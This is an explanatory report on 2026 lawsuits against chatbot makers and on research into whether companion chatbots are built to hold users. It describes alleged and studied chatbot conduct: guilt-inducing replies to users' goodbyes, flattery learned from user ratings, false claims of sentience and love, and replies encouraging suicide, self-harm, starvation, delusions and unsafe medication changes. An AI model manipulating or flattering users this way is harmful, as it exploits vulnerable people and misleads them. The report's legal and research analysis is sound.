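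OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination spares a company from fighting the same dispute before several judges, who might reach different conclusions. It can also delay the cases that are furthest along. Murphy halted all 12 cases until a permanent judge took over. In the meantime, he barred further challenges to the complaints, including demurrers, in which a defendant argues that a complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true.

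Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* emphasised the court's finding that the cases share questions of law and fact. Murphy found only that the cases were similar enough to manage together. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective or whether OpenAI harmed anyone, and each plaintiff must still prove their own injury.

Murphy also named the First Appellate District, which covers San Francisco, to review rulings in the proceeding. Kaley's case comes from Los Angeles, in the Second District. The First District's judges could disagree with a Second District opinion on platform design, so even a complete win for Kaley on appeal would not settle the law for the ChatGPT plaintiffs.

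By August the proceeding had a permanent judge, Ethan Schulman. On 4 August he approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to cooperate and avoid duplicating work, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The defendants now include Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families reply that choosing to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a product defect. If OpenAI wins this argument, the plaintiffs will lose an important claim but not necessarily their cases. Kaley lost her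 strict liability claims before trial but won on negligence, which most of the ChatGPT plaintiffs also allege.

By early December, neither a ruling on a demurrer nor a trial date had been reported in the coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, still treated it as an open question whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

### The federal murder-suicide case

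Judge Richard Seeborg issued the first notable chatbot ruling after the verdict, in Emily Lyons's case. He ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause her suit, not on whether OpenAI may be liable. OpenAI made the request on 11 March because the suit by Adams's estate was already under way in state court, according to the timeline in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, under which a federal court may sometimes stand aside for a parallel state case.

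Seeborg refused on 13 April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Although both estates bring the same types of claim over the same killing, he reasoned that a jury might find that GPT-4o helped to cause Adams's death without finding that it caused Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. The warning claims could also have different outcomes, because OpenAI might have known of a risk that users would harm themselves without knowing of a risk that they would attack someone else.

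He also criticised OpenAI for "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", referring to its account of the doctrine. He did not rule on whether Lyons's allegations were true or whether, if true, they would amount to a valid claim. As a result of the ruling, OpenAI has to defend GPT-4o's design before both a federal judge and Schulman, and either could rule on it first. The Los Angeles verdict had no bearing on this, because the dispute concerned the relationship between two courts and OpenAI had filed its motion two weeks before the jury decided.

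### Private suits since the verdict

The cases filed since March vary much more than the eight in the original petition. Some resemble Kaley's because users or their families say a chatbot drew someone in and made them ill. On 6 May Paul Hebert, who wrote a book on dependency and founded the AI Recovery Collective, sued over psychological harm that he says ChatGPT caused him in 2025. He also says that OpenAI did not respond to four notices about suicide that year. Tech Observer contrasts his case with the many that mainly allege psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported that in July a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

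Three of the suits filed on 14 October belong to the same group. Charbel Habib of Lebanon sued over his son Mathias, who died by suicide in April 2026 at 15. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and that it later romanticised death. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Habib, Mathias had no history of mental illness and the police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI cannot easily blame his home life the way Meta blamed Kaley's. But Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork, and the suit focuses more on what ChatGPT told him over a few months than on how much time he spent using it. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering.

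Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. In April an anonymous woman alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). On 29 April seven families sued over a February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. They allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that OpenAI chose not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). According to Edelson PC, which represents victims, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly.

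On 2 September the same firm filed 30 more suits over the shooting, in which eight people died, as The Guardian (2026) reported. The plaintiffs in these suits also allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). These 30 suits account for much of the rise in chatbot cases in 2026, and their central allegation is that a company knew about a threat and did not report it. Kaley's verdict offers little guidance on that allegation because her warning claim concerned what Meta and YouTube should have told their users, not what they should have told the police about one of them.

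OpenAI is contesting that duty in a woman's suit over another shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025. In September it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In one October case, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The case does not depend on attachment or engagement.

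Google also faces claims over Gemini, its general assistant. A North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently provided a dangerous version on school-issued laptops, and that their 13-year-old daughter developed a "life-threatening obsession" with it. They say Gemini then coached her in planning suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported in November that the case had moved to a federal court in California. Because it alleges a child's obsession, the case is much closer to Kaley's than most of the new suits against OpenAI are, though the school's role in supplying the laptop is a complication that Kaley's case did not have.

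### The states' suits against OpenAI

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026. Florida sued first, on 1 June, in a complaint that makes ten claims under state law and also names Altman as a defendant. Florida wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or comfort. New Mexico used the same theory against Meta and won a $567 million order in August, on top of a $375 million penalty from a jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

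Florida and OpenAI soon began disputing which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that a claim about children's data depends on a federal privacy law. On 10 July, Florida asked for the case to return to state court, where it had demanded a jury. As of 21 August, the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, had not ruled on that request.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, and the states share the same outside lawyers. The suits therefore mostly repeat one argument and are weak evidence that eight states independently judged OpenAI to have broken the law.

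The states rely mainly on their consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly and generally let an attorney general sue without an injured client. They accuse OpenAI of assuring the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. They cite OpenAI's origins as a non-profit, its unkept pledge of computing power for safety research, and its app's age ratings of 12 and 13. They contrast these with harms that include help with violence and suicide, encouragement of delusions, and dangerous medical advice.

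A state that alleges deception avoids much of what made Kaley's case hard. It usually has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that the product made a particular person ill. It does have to identify the misleading statements, which Kaley did not have to do.

The states also allege that some of OpenAI's models flattered users and imitated human emotion, and that this shows the company was trying to manipulate people, increase engagement and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix call this argument "highly reminiscent" of the claims against social media companies. It supports the deception case because promising safety while encouraging dependency would be misleading, and because a business that profits from more use has a motive to leave the flattery in. But the states have only alleged this so far, and a sycophantic model does not by itself prove that a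 company intended to make users dependent. A company might produce one by accident, for example by training it on ratings from users who like to hear that they are right.

Dependency is one of many issues in these complaints. The states also object to the collection of children's data, bad tax advice and AI agents that act against their users' wishes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents. A state could win on children's data without any court deciding whether ChatGPT is addictive.

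Texas makes the addiction claim more directly. On 23 October it sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### Is there direct evidence of the verdict's influence?

The clearest link between Kaley's trial and the chatbot cases is Rachel Lanier, who co-led the trial team that won the verdict and is now one of the four co-lead lawyers for the ChatGPT plaintiffs. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* presents the verdict as one of her qualifications. The verdict may well have strengthened her position among the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the trial gave her experience of persuading a jury with internal company documents. But she was already involved in the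 chatbot litigation before Kaley's trial began. Her name is on the November 2025 petition, and her firm helped to file one of the seven suits that month.

It is also unclear whether the verdict caused the California proceeding to grow. The proceeding had 12 cases in February, 19 at around the time of Lanier's appointment in August, and 33 on 1 December. It therefore gained about seven cases in the six months that included the verdict and 14 in the next four months. The timing is an imperfect guide to the cause, because lawyers need months to prepare a suit and a case may join the proceeding well after they file it. The faster growth after August could be a delayed effect of the verdict, but it could also be an effect of Meta's August settlement with the states or of publicity about the chatbot deaths. Some of the suits concern events that happened after the verdict, such as Mathias Habib's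 death. The 33 cases are still about one hundredth of the number of social media cases in California's courts.

The lawyers' public statements are no more conclusive. In the press release for the October suits, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center spoke about OpenAI's negligence and the vulnerability of teenagers. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law accused OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs". Neither mentioned the verdict, although Jain had said on the day it came out that its logic should apply to any technology product.

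Reports of the chatbot cases have not described a brief that relies on the verdict either. A lawyer would gain little from citing a jury's verdict as law. Kuhl's June decision upholding it would be more useful because it gives legal reasons, though Schulman does not have to follow them.

Bernard and Hendrix write that the August settlement with Meta "may have only whetted the appetite" of state attorneys general for suing technology companies. That settlement brought in thousands of times what Kaley won. Like New Mexico's win, it is a closer model for the October suits than a negligence verdict for one woman.

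There is even less evidence that the verdict has affected settlements. The only reported settlements by a chatbot company over harm to users are Character.AI's and Google's, and both companies settled before Kaley's jury had heard any evidence. By early December, no settlement had been reported in any of the cases against OpenAI.

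## Are companion chatbots designed to hold users as social media feeds are?

The lawsuits allege that chatbot makers built their systems to make users dependent. Research has found that popular companion apps often answer a goodbye in ways that keep people talking, and that conversations that turn romantic tend to run longer. There is much less evidence that anyone planned these effects. The usual motive for addictive design, selling more advertising, also doesn't fit many chatbots well. A company that charges a flat monthly fee loses money on every extra hour of conversation, though it gains if the customer becomes too attached to cancel.

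A chatbot plaintiff could win without proving that the company meant to addict anyone, because negligence, Kaley's main claim, requires carelessness rather than intent. Intent matters more for punitive damages.

### How the features compare

Infinite scroll and autoplay supply the next post or video before the user has decided to see it. Chatbots have no real equivalent, because the user has to think of something to say and type it after each reply. Every turn is a chance to stop, so whatever keeps people in a conversation has to work differently.

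| | Social media feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on | Infinite scroll and autoplay supply the next item | The user must write, though a reply may end in a question |
| Coming back | Notifications, often about what other people did | Messages that reopen a conversation, sometimes in a character's voice |
| Personal fit | Ranking based on what the user watched or clicked | Memory of past conversations and a stable persona |
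| Social reward | Likes and comments from other people | Displays of affection, praise and agreement |
| Leaving | The user closes the app | The user may say goodbye and get a reply that discourages leaving |

A chatbot's memory makes it harder to leave, because someone who switches has to start over with a chatbot that has no record of their past conversations. Character.AI sells "expanded memory" as part of a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). But people who use an assistant for work also want it to remember things, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that memory is harmful in itself.

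A persona gives the user a particular character to miss. On Character.AI, users can create one by supplying a name, a description and sample dialogue. People who use general assistants as companions do much the same. Members of one Reddit forum save a description of how their companion talks and paste it back into ChatGPT's settings when an update changes the tone. These users have done some of the design themselves, which has no close parallel in Kaley's case.

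A chatbot's displays of affection resemble the likes that Kaley used to check in the school bathroom. But a chatbot can produce affection at any hour and in any quantity, whereas likes have to come from other people.

Sycophancy is the chatbot behavior that most resembles a feed, because both can come from training on what users respond to. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a chatbot's replies, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. People tend to like being agreed with, so the chatbot learns to agree. A feed's ranking system learns in a similar way from clicks and viewing time. A chatbot can therefore learn to flatter users, and a feed to hook them, without an engineer writing an instruction to do so.

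### What happens when users say goodbye

The strongest experimental evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper. The researchers tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this test 200 times on each app and classified the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the chatbot would suffer.

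| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). Including Flourish lowers the average to 31 percent. The Flourish result may be the most useful one for a plaintiff because it suggests that a careful company can build a companion that lets users leave.

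The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, send a goodbye, and receive one of six replies at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper describes the increase as up to 14 times, but the baseline was very low, and the gain in time was about 80 seconds. The experiment did not measure whether people came back the next day or whether the extra time would add up over months.

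Simulated attachment was the weakest of the five tactics. People who read that the chatbot existed solely for them and needed them stayed for only 42 seconds. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. Curiosity seems to have kept people talking more than any bond did, at least with a companion they had just met. The effect might be different in a relationship that has lasted months.

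The results better fit the broader idea of addictive design, which is keeping people longer than they intend. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite. Greater enjoyment was not the reason people stayed longer.

Autoplay can work in every session, but goodbyes to chatbots are fairly rare. In three sets of real conversations, only 12 to 23 percent included one, although people said goodbye more often in long conversations.

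De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to judge a fictional company by its chatbot's reply to a goodbye. On a 100-point scale of whether the company deserved to be sued, a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm scored 37 and the needy reply scored 31. The neutral reply and the "one more thing" reply both scored 17. Participants therefore seemed to find "one more thing", the tactic that held people longest, no more blameworthy than a neutral reply. A lawyer who built a case on that tactic would have to explain to the jury why it was wrong.

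As for intent, the paper points out that the apps earn more when people stay longer, and it describes the replies as tactics that the apps "deploy". But the researchers say they do not know whether developers wrote instructions for these replies or training produced them, or whether designers know how common they are. On Character.AI, where the researchers talked to popular characters, a possessive reply may instead come from a character that a user wrote to be possessive. A court could order the company to produce its instructions and test results, which would answer the question of intent far better than an outside audit can.

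### Love and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, reported a less definite finding than Futrelle described in The Nation. Futrelle wrote that the study had found that chatbots' expressions of love "doubled user engagement".

The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. They used a language model to label the messages using 28 categories, such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. The researchers checked 560 of these labels themselves and agreed with 78 percent.

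After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message that did not. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50 percent longer. The romantic result holds whether the user or the chatbot sent the message, but Futrelle mentions only the chatbot's messages and treats the correlation as causal. Moore and colleagues say that talk of love may keep people in a conversation, or that people already absorbed in one may be more likely to talk of love. Results from 19 people who came forward because they had been harmed also cannot show what ordinary users experience.

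The logs are better evidence of how the chatbots responded. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In over a third of their messages, the chatbots claimed that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance.

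A company can change these responses, and the researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots never express love or claim to be sentient. To test whether such messages prolong use, a company could give some users a version that does not return affection. If a company has run that test, the results should be among the first documents a plaintiff's lawyer requests.

### Do people go looking for an AI partner?

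The Nation's article also cited an MIT Media Lab study to argue that attachment usually happens by accident. According to the article, only 6.5 percent of users on the Reddit forum "My Boyfriend is AI" had deliberately sought an AI relationship, and the rest had stumbled into one.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, not a sample of its users. Members described how a relationship had begun in only 16.7 percent of the posts. It was unintended in 10.2 percent of all posts and deliberate in 6.5 percent, or about 61 and 39 percent of the posts that gave an origin. Unintended relationships seem to be more common, but top-ranked posts favour the stories that members like. The researchers also note that members often stress that they were not looking for a companion, partly to present themselves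 as sensible.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 36.7 percent of posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6 percent for Character.AI and 1.6 percent for Replika. This supports Futrelle's point that the issue extends beyond companion apps, although the percentages do not measure the apps' popularity because Replika's users have their own forum.

Users who asked a chatbot for help with work and then fell in love with it did not plan to, and the study cannot show whether OpenAI intended such attachments. But OpenAI can no longer say they were unforeseeable, and a negligence claim depends on what a company should have foreseen.

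More recently, *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about companion chatbots. Although the search terms favoured relationship language, only 45 percent of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. Of 970 posts that focused on relationships, about 46 percent concerned companionship, about 46 percent romance and 8 percent sexual content. These users wrote much more about companionship than about the sexual role-play that lawsuits and news reports draw attention to. Neither forum study tested whether any design feature made people stay.

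### What did the companies know?

Kaley's lawyers had internal documents in which Meta discussed winning over children. The public record on chatbots contains little comparable evidence, and much of the record is allegation.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the app's characters "were designed to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Many details in that version of the complaint, including usage data, were blacked out. On the central point, the complaint relies on outside sources rather than company records. It quotes Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, as saying that the chatbots are "designed to create emotional bonds", and a news site as saying that young people are "extremely addicted".

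The state filed an unredacted version in October. Most of the new details that Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* are examples of dangerous conversations. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user's weight and told them to starve. If true, this is damning, but it is hardly simulated attachment, and cruelty seems unlikely to keep people using the app. The filing also quotes a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre about an abusive chatbot. The email could help prove that the company knew its characters might abuse users, but it does not show a plan to make users dependent. The circumstances of the conversations are unclear, and Horwitz reports that Character.AI has said it prioritises safety and that Google denies any role in developing the app.

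Kentucky's argument that Character.AI rushed its product to market is stronger. The company's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot that Google declined to release, citing safety concerns among other reasons. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the founders understood the dangers and went ahead anyway. The complaint quotes one of them, Noam Shazeer, saying in a 2023 interview that they wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

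Meta had written internal standards on romantic conversations with children, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Futrelle, the company's legal, public policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved them, so it would be hard for Meta to argue that nobody had considered the possibility of such conversations. Meta told Reuters that the passages about romance were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. The standards set out what a chatbot was allowed to say, but they do not show that Meta wanted romance in order to increase use, which a claim of addictive design would require.

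OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-documented case linking user approval to sycophancy. The company released the update on 25 April 2025, making the model noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in a blog post that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measurements and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

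In November 2025 The New York Times reported that users who had the new version were more likely to come back every day, and that this result outweighed the staff's doubts. It also reported that an internal memo from October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Almost any consumer business would like more daily customers, so the memo alone proves little. The April decision is more serious because staff had both a warning about the model's behaviour and a measure of its popularity, and they chose popularity.

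OpenAI chose to train on user approval, and flattery seems to have been a side effect that it then failed to stop. The episode therefore does not quite support Futrelle's description of chatbots as "sycophantic by design", though OpenAI's conduct may be enough for a negligence claim.

Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, and what OpenAI learned from it is not evidence of what the company knew before he died. His family would need earlier evidence, such as the internal warnings about GPT-4o that the November 2025 suits allege. The episode is much more useful to people who were harmed later in 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update, but Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5, released that August, was still sycophantic in the conversations they examined.

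### Does an extra hour make money?

The Nation's subheading calls addictive features "basically the business model for companion bots". Whether this is true of a given company depends on how it charges users.

Suppose someone spends an extra hour on a social media feed and sees 60 advertisements, each worth one cent to the company. Delivering that hour's posts and videos costs the company five cents, so it makes a profit of 55 cents.

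Now suppose they spend the hour with a chatbot they already pay $10 a month for. They send 60 messages, and each reply costs the company half a cent in computing. The company spends 30 cents and earns nothing extra.

Attachment can still pay, because it delays cancellation:

| | Casual subscriber | Attached subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a month | 10 | 20 |
| Monthly fee | $10 | $10 |
| Monthly computing cost | $3 | $6 |
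| Months before cancelling | 5 | 12 |
| Total left for the company | $35 | $48 |

A subscriber who is attached to a companion chatbot earns the company less each month but more in total, because they stay subscribed longer. The company would lose money on them if they talked to the chatbot for more than about 33 hours a month. Its ideal customer is therefore too attached to cancel but seldom sends messages, while a feed funded by advertising benefits most from users who spend as much time on it as possible.

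Some companies act as if use costs them money. Character.AI has put people in a waiting room when traffic was too heavy and let subscribers skip the queue. Members of the "My Boyfriend is AI" forum complain about limits on how much they can talk to GPT-4o. A feed that earned money from every minute of use would have no reason to limit use. Attachment can also bring in money. One member of the same forum, who had lost access to a companion on GPT-4o, wrote of applying for 13-hour work shifts to pay to get him back.

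A young company may also want heavy use because it impresses investors. Character.AI was worth more than $1 billion by March 2023, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026). It introduced its subscription only that May, so investors were presumably paying for its technology and growing audience rather than its subscription income. The company still filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. By then it also faced lawsuits and had restricted its service for minors, so its failure does not prove that attachment is unprofitable.

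Advertising can make a longer session profitable. Suppose the chatbot in the example is free and shows an advertisement after every fifth message, which comes to 12 an hour. If each advertisement earns four cents, the extra hour brings in 48 cents, costs 30 cents and leaves a profit of 18 cents. If each earns less than two and a half cents, the company still loses money. A company whose chatbot carries valuable enough advertising therefore has much the same reason as Instagram to prolong a session.

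A company can also use what people tell a chatbot to target advertisements to them elsewhere. It then profits from what users confide even if the conversation itself contains no advertisements, and people confide more in someone they trust. Meta and OpenAI have both announced plans to use data from their AI products to target advertising, according to Tech Justice Law's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). One plaintiff sued Perplexity, Meta and Google over the alleged use of chatbot transcripts for this purpose but dropped the case, so it did not resolve the issue.

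The goodbye study gives a rough check on whether advertising explains manipulative replies. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising and had the highest rates of these replies. But Chai also carried advertising, and its rate was the lowest of the five apps that produced any, well below that of Replika, which had no advertising. Six apps are too few to settle the question, but advertising is clearly not the whole explanation.

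The business-model claim is most convincing for dedicated companion apps. These apps would sell poorly if users did not grow fond of the companion, so their makers cannot easily call attachment an accident. But selling companionship is not in itself careless, and a plaintiff would still have to identify a feature that a careful company would have left out, such as replies that make users feel guilty for going to bed. The maker of a general assistant can more plausibly call attachment a side effect, because it also earns money from people who want help with code or homework and have no attachment to the assistant.

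Chatbot companies often reply that they do not optimise for time spent. This is easy to believe of a company that charges a flat subscription fee, but it is a weak defence, because such a company makes its money from people who keep coming back and do not cancel. It would be more revealing to know whether the company has tested how affection and flattery affect return visits and cancellations.

### What have the companies changed?

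In August 2025, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT, including directing people in distress to outside help and sending some conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be at risk of physical harm. The company also said that it would make ChatGPT more empathic. That may help someone in a crisis, but human-like empathy is one of the features that the ChatGPT plaintiffs say made users dependent. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, despite the grief that users had expressed on the forums over changes to the model, which suggests that the company cared about more than keeping users attached.

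Character.AI made a larger change in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 from 24 November. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children could still get in with a false birth date, and that a replacement feature called Stories still offered them romantic and violent plots. The company has also added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a journalist tried to reproduce the behaviour described in Kentucky's complaint and could not. However, one person's test of a system with millions of characters is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

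These restrictions may not survive Character.AI's bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). One bidder has offered $10 million for assets that include the app and records of users' conversations, according to the blogger Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. A new owner could try to win back lost users by readmitting the teenagers whom Character.AI had shut out.

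## Can a chatbot's design be judged apart from what it says?

A chatbot's design can be judged only partly apart from what it says. A court doesn't need to read a chatbot's replies to decide whether the company should have checked its users' ages. Affection and flattery are harder to separate from speech, because the company designs them but users encounter them only as words. When a complaint is about a particular reply, the court may have nothing to judge apart from the words.

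### Why Kaley's lawyers blamed features

Kaley's lawyers left the posts she had seen out of her case partly because of Section 230 and partly because of the First Amendment, which makes it very hard to win damages for the effect of published words or pictures. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit that blamed a suicide on a song's lyrics.

Judge Kuhl had accepted this approach long before Kaley's trial. On 13 October 2023, the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2023) ruled on three sample complaints by other young users. It let a negligence claim proceed on the theory that features such as endless scroll harm children whatever they are watching. Kuhl drew on a case about readers who fell ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, in which the judges had distinguished a book's paper and print from the ideas in it. Kuhl compared the platforms' features to the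 paper and print.

She kept to this distinction as the trial approached. In 2025 she let experts testify about the platforms' design, but wrote that negligence could not rest on a company's "decision to allow certain content", according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). That November she refused to decide three of the test cases without a trial, according to *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025) from the plaintiffs' law firm Panish Shea Ravipudi.

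A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content than a social media platform's. Kaley's complaint about autoplay would be the same whatever videos she had watched. If everything a companion chatbot wrote to a lonely teenager were replaced, any lack of an age check would remain, but the affection would be gone, because it consisted of the words. A chatbot company also supplies the system that writes those words, whereas Instagram hosts posts written by other people.

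The allegations in the chatbot suits fall into three rough groups:

| Kind of allegation | Typical examples | Nearest equivalent in Kaley's case |
|---|---|---|
| Features apart from speech | No age check, session limit or alert to parents | Endless scroll, autoplay |
| Manner of speech | A human-like persona, affection, flattery | None that is close, since other people wrote most of what she read |
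| Particular statements | A reply that encourages suicide or gives a false diagnosis | The posts, which the jury had to disregard |

Most complaints mix claims about a chatbot's design with claims about what it says. In the suit over a 13-year-old girl's use of Gemini on a school laptop, her lawyers allege that a feature was missing, because Google never alerted her parents or the school. They also object to particular statements, saying that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders and coached her to hide her distress. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). That could result from how Gemini talked, the lack of any limit, or both.

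Mixing allegations about a chatbot's design with allegations about what it says does little harm to a lawsuit at first. In California's state courts, as Kuhl explained, a claim survives a demurrer if any of its allegations would support it. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could therefore get past that stage with a few allegations about missing safeguards, even if a judge thought the rest of the claim concerned protected speech. The court must separate the two kinds of allegations later, when it tells jurors what they may consider.

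### The jury did not find a defective product

Kuhl's 2023 ruling is also why the Los Angeles jury never considered whether Instagram or YouTube was a defective product. Of the 13 claims in the plaintiffs' master complaint, she dismissed the four that relied on product liability law: strict liability for design, strict liability for failure to warn, and a negligence version of each. She let ordinary negligence proceed against every company, and fraudulent concealment against Meta. She described the outcome the same way in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). The plaintiffs then brought back the warning claim as what they called a "non product" claim, which the same court's *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer* discusses.

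Kuhl gave three reasons for keeping product law out:

- Courts created product liability for buyers who had no direct dealings with the manufacturer and could not easily prove what it had done wrong. Social media users deal directly with the company, and these plaintiffs accused it of deliberate choices.
- California has two tests for a design defect. One asks whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Both assume a fixed object with a known purpose, such as a lawn mower. A grandmother may want a social media site for pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants it for finding customers.
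- The platforms adapt to each user. Kuhl thought it made more sense to treat this as a course of conduct, and she compared using product law to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

Much of this applies even more strongly to chatbots. A chatbot's replies vary more from user to user than a feed's layout does, and people use ChatGPT for purposes as different as coding and companionship. A judge who followed Kuhl's reasoning closely would probably dismiss the strict liability claims against OpenAI.

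But her reasoning has weaker points. People who want different things from a chatbot may still agree on what it should never do. Nobody who opens an assistant for homework help expects it to help plan a suicide. A companion app also has a narrower purpose than Instagram or ChatGPT, so a jury could more easily weigh its benefits against its risks.

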